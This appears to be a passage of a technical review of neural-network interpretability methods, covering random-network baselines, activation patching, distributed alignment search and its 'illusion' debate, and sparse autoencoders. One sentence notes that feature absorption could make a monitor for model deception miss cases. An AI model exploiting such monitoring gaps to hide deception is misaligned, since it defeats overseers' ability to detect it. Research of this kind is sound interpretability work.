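In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to appear responsive by chance.

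*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are all random. Several of its principal components correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is a harder problem because it isn't luck, since random layers scramble the words of a review but preserve much of the information in them.

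The proposed remedy is to compare a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, $p$ is about 0.01.

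Beating probes trained on random copies of the network is much harder than beating guessing. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but did not significantly beat the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third test, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variation before any block had processed them. Random blocks reduced this to about 38%, while trained blocks slightly increased it.

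The trained BERT still contains information about sentiment. The test shows only that a linear probe could have read sentiment about as well from an untrained BERT. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe would find a pattern even where none exists, and randomly rotating a layer shows whether a result depends on the neuron axes, as it did for *Network Dissection*. All of these tests examine what a layer contains, so researchers have to change the activations to find out what the network uses.

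### Removing a direction

The simplest change is to remove the direction that a probe has found. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation vector is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

Removing a decoder's direction $w$ from a network's activation vector makes the vector's projection onto $w$ zero and leaves its projections onto all perpendicular directions unchanged. Setting one neuron to zero is the special case in which $w$ has a single nonzero weight. If the network still does its task as well as before, it probably doesn't need that direction.

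A network might still use a property after the direction found by a probe is removed, because the same information may be available along other directions. Iterated nullspace projection therefore trains a new probe after each removal and removes that probe's direction too, until no linear probe can decode the property. Amnesic probing then checks whether the network's output has changed.

Removing a probe's direction can also make an unused property look important. Suppose neuron 1's activation is $A + B$ and neuron 2's is $B$. A probe for $A$ subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1, so its direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. Suppose also that later layers use only neuron 2 and therefore never use $A$. Removing the probe's direction replaces both activations with their average, $A/2 + B$, which adds half of $A$ to neuron 2. With $A = 2$ and $B = 1$, the activations change from $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$. Neuron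 2's activation doubles, so the output changes even though the network did not use $A$ before the removal.

### Swapping values between two inputs

Removing some of a network's activity usually shows only that its performance gets worse. Swapping in activity from another input lets researchers predict a specific change in the output. For example, a researcher might run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save some of its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of the new ones. If the model now outputs "Paris", the swapped activations are enough to determine the city. Researchers call this method activation patching or an interchange intervention.

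To swap values along only one direction $v$ of length 1, from a source input to a base input, they compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

When $v$ is a single neuron, this replaces that neuron's activation and leaves the rest alone.

A swap can reveal redundancy that ablation hides. In the earlier example of two neurons that both detect beds, removing either one left the output unchanged. But if a picture contains no bed, copying an activation of 1 into either neuron makes the later neuron respond as if there were a bed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that, for a network of this kind, checking which neurons are sufficient on their own doesn't distinguish between "neuron 1", "neuron 2" and "both" as the explanation, but setting each neuron separately leaves only "both".

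### Learning which directions to swap

A researcher can't try swapping along every possible direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions from examples. DAS is the population counterpart of swapping one neuron.

Their example is a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

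$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The answer is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Neuron 1 looks like the natural candidate for representing $x_1$. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 should turn the answer from false to true.

| What is swapped | Activations | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | False |
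| Neuron 1 | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Direction (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | True |

The direction (0.94, 0.34) works because it undoes the rotation, so projecting onto it gives exactly $x_1$. Swapping along it gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping neuron 1 gives the right answer for 15 of them. That score overstates how well swapping neuron 1 works, because only four of the swaps should change the answer, and neuron 1 fails on one of those four.

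In a network whose workings are unknown, DAS has five steps:

1. Write down a simple algorithm for the task and choose one of its variables.
2. For a base input and a source input, work out what the algorithm would output if the variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
3. Run the network on both inputs and swap its activations along a trial direction, or along several perpendicular directions together.
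4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.
5. After training on many pairs, measure how often the outputs match on new pairs.

The network's own weights stay fixed. The final percentage is the interchange accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if every variable gets a perfect score, all the tested changes have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The researcher also has to decide how many directions to swap. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately for each number of directions and keeping the best result, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that also learns this number.

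Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of items and output whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. Using DAS, they found one direction for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, with an interchange accuracy of 100%.

They also got 100% on a language task, where the subspace seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Closer inspection showed that it consisted of two smaller representations, one for each word. The swap worked because copying the representations of both words also copies the relation between them. So even a perfect score may not show what a subspace represents.

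### How a swap can wake a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more serious objection that a learned direction can change the output exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to represent the property.

Their simplest case is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden neurons with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Neuron 1 varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 can affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Neuron 3 does all the work. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

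| What is swapped | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives a perfect result without changing neuron 3. The projection onto $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ differs between the two inputs only because neuron 1 differs. But the swap spreads the change equally over neurons 1 and 2, which raises neuron 2 to a level it never reaches on a real input. The direction correlates with $x$ because of neuron 1 and affects the output because of neuron 2.

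DAS trains directions to have the right effect, so it can find such combinations. They are likely to occur in MLP blocks, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in a block like GPT-2's have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, like "Anna and Tom reached the park, and Tom handed the ball to". The model should continue with the other name, "Anna". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. They nonetheless used DAS to look for the signal among the block's neurons, and also in the residual stream after layer 8.

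The effect of each swap is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

| What is swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction among the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
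| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that three of the later heads that pick the name can't read it.)

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Swapping all the MLP neurons together did not weaken the preference at all. Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the MLP learned in training.

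They acknowledge that the block might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the swap disturbs only one. They think this is unlikely to be common. They argue that such a direction should exist in almost any MLP block between two parts of a network that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those blocks held a pair of cancelling signals.

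### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes everyone who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about the network's geometry, and they point out that real representations usually have disconnected parts too, because activations can also vary along directions that don't affect later layers.

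They use the copying network to show that the test can reject a correct answer. Neuron 3, which does all the copying, has the direction (0, 0, 1), which splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 keeps only 20% of its effect and appears to be an illusion.

The 20% depends on whether the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1, is rescaled before the swap. Wu and colleagues use it as it is. If it is first rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 keeps. Either way, the test can't distinguish the real direction from the misleading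 one in a network this small. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the MLP's activations can affect the stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the search and got an interchange accuracy of about 4% among the MLP neurons and 70% in the residual stream. In their view, 4% means that DAS found nothing, so there is no illusion to explain. They add that a reduction in preference can be misleading. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference halves but its answer stays the same.

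That example is far from the actual case. GPT-2 Small favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and roughly halving the log-odds lowers that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. So the direction has a real effect, but a small one by the standard DAS normally uses.

Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model give the wrong city for a landmark. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source fact's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

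The two groups agree that, when GPT-2 processes the sentences with two names, the signal is in the residual stream and the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little or nothing to it. They disagree about whether a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway counts as a discovery. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network would make the misleading direction look like the real one. Their case therefore relies on treating MLP blocks and attention heads as natural units, which they defend on the grounds that the two have different functions.

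### Later evidence about learned subspaces

Later work has mostly strengthened doubts about relying on interchange accuracy alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, existing methods of this kind can produce explanations for random networks.

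This problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible, because a more flexible search, like a nonlinear probe, can find structure that the network doesn't have. DAS originally allowed only rotations, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form that can learn any invertible function.

Learned subspaces can still be useful despite these results. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream passed several independent checks. It kept its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the swap, and confirming any result with further tests. It is also useful to check whether the swapped activations resemble those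 that real inputs produce. In the copying network, (3, 2, 1) would fail this check, because on real inputs neuron 2 is never active and neurons 1 and 3 are always equal.

### How far the doubts apply to single neurons

A good label for a neuron does not prove that the network uses that neuron, just as a good probe does not prove that the network uses a direction. Wu and colleagues cite the labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL that Huang and colleagues tested, which had little or no effect on their own. Comparing the trained network with random copies is as necessary for neurons as it is for directions. If a researcher reports the best of 3,072 neurons, the fair comparison is with the best of 3,072 neurons in each random copy.

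Selecting neurons involves a much smaller search than DAS does, because the network's design determines what the neurons are before anyone looks at the data, whereas DAS can adjust thousands of weights to produce the desired effect. Arora and colleagues add that learned dictionaries only approximate the original activations, which leaves an error that is hard to interpret. Using the neurons themselves avoids this error. Choosing a set of neurons can still overfit, so Arora and colleagues selected theirs on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

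Dormant pathways are also less of a problem for single neurons. Swapping one neuron's activation between two inputs changes the output only if that activation differs between the inputs and affects the output. Swapping along a learned direction can change the output even when no single neuron has both properties, because the direction can combine a neuron that differs between the inputs with another that affects the output.

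Cancellation between neurons can still mislead. Suppose three neurons all have activation $x$, and the output is $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping neuron 1 alone changes the output from 1 to 5, so neuron 1 seems to carry the signal. But swapping neurons 1 and 2 together leaves the output at 1, because their effects always cancel. Swapping larger groups of neurons is therefore a useful check here too. However, training would have to produce this cancellation in the weights of particular neurons, while a misleading direction can exist even when an MLP's weights are random.

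A researcher who fixes the units in advance may miss what the network does. In the rotated network of Geiger and colleagues, no single neuron represents $x_1$, although one direction represents it exactly. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2. No single head was enough to change the model's answer, and even the two most important heads together had an interchange accuracy below 20%. A learned subspace can still help researchers find individual neurons to test, as it did in work on how language models add numbers.

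## Finding directions without labels

A probe needs labelled examples and DAS needs a hypothesis about the algorithm, so neither can find a property that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, and people work out afterwards what each direction represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild the activation vectors of another network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple version with two steps:

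$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is a direction of length 1. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in $f$, plus a constant. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Researchers often call the directions "features", but "learned features" is clearer, because a direction may not match anything the network represents.

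Training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from only a few directions. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed rule. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero.

The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows why the penalty helps. Five features share two dimensions, and feature 1 alone gives the activation vector (1, 0). An autoencoder could rebuild this vector exactly by using feature 1's direction at strength 1, or those of its neighbours, features 2 and 5, at strength 1.62 each. Total activity is 1 in the first solution and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. The encoder can find it by multiplying each projection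 by 1.45, subtracting 0.45 and setting negative results to 0, which gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four.

The same example shows how the method can fail. When features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points exactly in feature 2's direction, with a length of 0.62. The sparsest reconstruction uses only feature 2, which is absent from the input.

A sparse autoencoder therefore assumes that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few fixed directions, each with its own strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates this into the claim that each feature lies along a single line and the claim that the network's state is a sum of a few such features.

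Bricken's group had first tried to avoid needing a dictionary by training language models whose neurons were rarely active, but many neurons still had several meanings. A model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose there are four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Giving the neuron two meanings therefore lowers the loss, even without superposition.

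### Rating neurons and learned features

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 learned features. One author rated how interpretable neurons and learned features were, without knowing which was which. The samples came from eleven equal intervals between zero and the highest activation, because neurons with several meanings often seem to have only one in their strongest examples.

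The author rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and learned features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median interval from a learned feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a separate test, a language model read a description of each unit and predicted which tokens the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

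The gap is large, but the only human rater had helped develop the method. The model was also tiny, with 512 neurons in its only MLP block, so each neuron may have had to serve more functions than a neuron in a large model does.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a much larger comparison on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, and had to pick which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones.

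The researchers tested 80 neurons from each network and paired each neuron with a learned direction. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most, then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. Both methods rebuild activations as sums of directions, but non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers.

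In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer by noticing which kinds of object the two sets of images showed, without recognising the pattern itself. The later experiments reduced this problem by matching the objects in both sets. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched objects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
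| VGG16, matched objects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with learned directions than with neurons every time, although they did far better than chance with both. The directions also affected the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

The choice of unit also affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 scored significantly better than VGG16 when the units were learned directions, but the two did not differ significantly when the units were neurons. In an automated version of the neuron test by Zimmermann and colleagues, VGG16 had scored slightly higher.

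Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50. Their evidence is a score for how closely a direction $d$ matches a single neuron in a layer of $p$ neurons:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt p - \lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt p - 1}$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's weights, which are never negative, and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is its length. The score ranges from 0, for a direction that weights every neuron equally, to 1, for a direction made of one neuron. In a layer of 100 neurons, a direction that weights 36 neurons equally and the rest at zero has a score of 0.44. ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's averaged 0.45, so ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons. This is consistent with superposition, but features that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes would also lower the score.

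The design also favoured the learned directions. If a neuron responded to two patterns, the experiment paired it with a direction for the more common one and left the other out. People may have found one part of a neuron's behaviour easier to recognise than all of it. A complete explanation of the neuron would also need the remaining directions.

### Features that split and absorb one another

The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, which changes what the autoencoder finds. In Bricken's smallest dictionary, with 512 learned features, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing any data as a string of characters. With 4,096 features, three responded to base64: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did.

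Bricken and colleagues consider this splitting fairly harmless, because a small dictionary can summarize a large one. The third base64 feature also revealed a distinction they had not thought to look for. But the number of learned features depends on the size of the dictionary, so it does not show how many features the network has.

Absorption is a more serious problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learned features could identify a word's first letter. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short".

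A different learned feature, specific to the word "short", was active instead. Ablating this feature strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. But ablating only the part of it that did not lie along a probe's direction for S had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes the autoencoder to leave some features inactive on inputs that have them. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. Rebuilding the vector for "short" from both directions takes a total activity of 2. A learned feature that points halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by combining the two and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short",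 even though the network represents the two features separately.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not solve the problem. Someone who used a learned feature to monitor a model for deception might miss cases that a more specific feature had absorbed. Researchers still use the first-letter test to measure absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on learning hierarchies of features, uses it to measure both splitting and absorption.

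### What the reconstruction leaves out

A reconstruction is almost never exact, so an explanation based on learned features omits part of what the network computes. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. The share of performance that survives is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

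where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If the loss is 3.00 for the intact model, 3.21 with the reconstruction and 4.00 with zeros, the reconstruction recovers 79%.

That figure is for Bricken's main dictionary. A dictionary with 131,072 learned features (256 per neuron) recovered 94.5%. Bricken's group warned against reading too much into such percentages. A network probably has many rare features that each contribute little to the average loss, so explaining the last few percent could take a very large number of learned features.

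A good reconstruction may still use the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests four autoencoder designs on artificial activation vectors with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, with one of the three finding 3 out of 3,200.

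Interference is severe with so many features active in so few dimensions. The fourth design, TopK, still found 99.9% of the directions, so the vectors contained enough information to identify them. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true of real ones, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. They mostly found the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction.

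### Learned features from random networks

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers usually judge learned features by how well people or language models can label them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested whether this measure depends on whether the network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled a sample of the learned features and then used the labels to judge which tokens in other passages would activate them.

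In many settings, the labels were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, though the difference was clearer in the smallest models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

Features from a random network can have accurate labels because the network still gives the same word similar activations each time. An autoencoder can then learn a feature for the word "nature", and the label "the word *nature*" will be accurate even though the network has computed nothing of interest. Heap and colleagues found that features in every layer of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while later layers of trained networks had features that responded to a wider range.

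This agrees with an earlier check by Bricken's group, who shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, and the group could not make sense of the rest. Trained networks contain something that random ones lack, but an average label score is a poor way to detect it.

A random dictionary can also do well on a trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for their feature labels, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of whether changing features changes the right facts in the output, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The fully trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations somewhat better, explaining 85% of the variance against 79%.

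### Days of the week on a circle

All these problems can occur even if each of the network's features lies along a single direction, and some features may not. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, and the months of the year on another circle.

If Monday is at angle 0 and the days are evenly spaced, the projections onto Monday's direction are:

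| Day | Projection |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This direction doesn't separate Tuesday from Sunday, but the two days lie on opposite sides of Monday along a second, perpendicular direction. The positions along both directions together identify the day, much as the activity of several motor cells indicates the direction of an arm movement.

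Not every group of directions is a multi-dimensional feature, since two unrelated features also span a plane. Engels's group therefore required that no rotation could split the feature into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be ruled out because they are independent, and separate directions for each breed of dog would be ruled out because they are never active together. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the group scored how close each candidate came.

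To find the circles, they grouped an autoencoder's learned features by how similar their directions were, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years scored in the top 30. They found few other interpretable examples, and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels's group asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the starting day's representation to another point on the circle and replaced everything else with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer's activations.

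A model can represent days on a circle without adding days by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Copying part of the model's activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer "February". The model uses the circle of months to identify the starting month, but it adds ordinary numbers and represents their sum on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

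It is also unclear whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels's group found that "very early on Monday" shifted the representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle tracked time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with exact times and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

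The model then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the representation of Wednesday halfway to Thursday changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted time by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the representation usually stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the centre of the circle.

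Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Seven directions in a plane would look much the same, as the five directions of the pentagon do. One direction per day may therefore describe the weekdays well enough, although a list of seven directions would not show that Tuesday is next to Monday. Weekdays are naturally discrete, and they leave open whether a continuous property such as colour would behave differently.

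### Many directions for one curve

If a network represents a property along a curve, a sparse autoencoder tends to break the curve into pieces. Suppose the points lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has four directions: right, up, left and down. Rebuilding a point at 45 degrees takes two of them at strength 0.71 each, for a total activity of 1.41. A fifth direction at 45 degrees would rebuild it with a total of 1. The penalty on total activity therefore favours adding more directions around the circle, each covering a small part of it.

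Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves and curved surfaces) for properties such as temperature, age, colour and year in Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally, a small group of an autoencoder's learned features would be active together for every value of a property, and their strengths would give the value. At the other extreme, each feature would be active only for its own narrow range of values. In five autoencoder designs, the researchers found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant features covering overlapping ranges.

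Some of the features learned for calendar years were active for years with a particular last digit, while others indicated the decade. Identifying the year 1923 from these features would take at least one of each kind.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several complaints about sparse autoencoders. A label for one learned feature describes only part of a property. Increasing one feature alone can push the activations off the curve, to values that no real input produces. Two training runs can divide the same curve differently, so they produce different dictionaries even if both are accurate.

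Their remedy is to regroup the learned features by when they are active. Let $s_j$ be 1 if learned feature $j$ is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit a model in which the other features determine the odds that feature $i$ is active:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ active})}{P(i \text{ inactive})} = 2\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

The number $b_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. A positive $c_{ij}$ means two features tend to be active together, and a negative $c_{ij}$ means one tends to be inactive when the other is active. A strong link of either kind suggests the two features belong to the same curve. Comparing directions, as Engels's group did, can miss such links, because features for different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions.

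The method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Unlike separate labels, each group shows how a property's values relate to one another. But a researcher has to read many activations together, and the groups are unreliable when a learned feature belongs to more than one property. Bhalla's team calls regrouping a workaround until there are methods that look for curves directly.

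### Regions instead of directions

Both lines and curves leave out how later layers respond. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) points out that a direction can change meaning as its strength grows. Suppose an input has strength $h$ along some direction, and two later neurons have activations $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(3h-6)$. At $h = 1$ their activations are (1, 0), and at $h = 4$ they are (4, 6). Increasing the strength along a fixed direction in the first layer has changed the direction in the later layer. In one of the paper's experiments, scaling up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

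"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes regions of activation space as the unit instead. In a ReLU network, every later neuron is either on or off for a given activation vector. As long as none of them switches, the rest of the network computes one fixed set of weighted sums. The vectors that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form a flat-sided region called a polytope. A list with a one or a zero for each later neuron identifies the polytope.

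If regions correspond to meanings, inputs with similar lists should have similar meanings. Black and colleagues grouped inputs to GPT-2 Small by their lists alone and found coherent groups, such as terms for patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, region boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. There was no such difference in an untrained network.

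Other results were less favourable. Directions that the researchers learned from GPT-2 Small also seemed to have mostly single meanings, which reduces the need for regions. They had expected a direction's meaning to change where boundaries were dense. They found dense boundaries when they scaled activations down, but scaling activations up also changed the predicted class, even though there were few boundaries there.

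Regions describe a ReLU network's nonlinearities exactly, unlike directions. But each region corresponds to a pattern of neurons being on or off. Ten neurons can have up to 1,024 such patterns, and a real network has far too many regions to list. A region also can't be broken down into features to study one at a time, as a sum of directions can. Black's group was unsure whether the added precision justified these drawbacks. Each boundary is where one neuron switches on or off, so describing a region exactly means going back to the states of individual neurons.

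## Small groups of neurons as the unit

A unit can also be a small set of neurons that act together. Like a direction, it can represent something that no single neuron represents. But the neurons are already part of the network, so a researcher can test the set without learning any weights. The hard part is choosing which neurons to include, since there are far too many possible sets to try. Researchers therefore start by estimating how much each neuron affects the output.

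### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that accounts for a particular behaviour. The usual way to find a circuit of neurons has four steps:

1. Choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is" after "The parents".
2. Estimate every neuron's effect on $m$.
3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activations.
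4. Measure how much of the behaviour survives, then repeat with other values of $k$.

Ablating neurons one at a time would measure their effects directly, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. If $x$ is "The parents" and $x'$ is "The parent", the score of neuron $i$ is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

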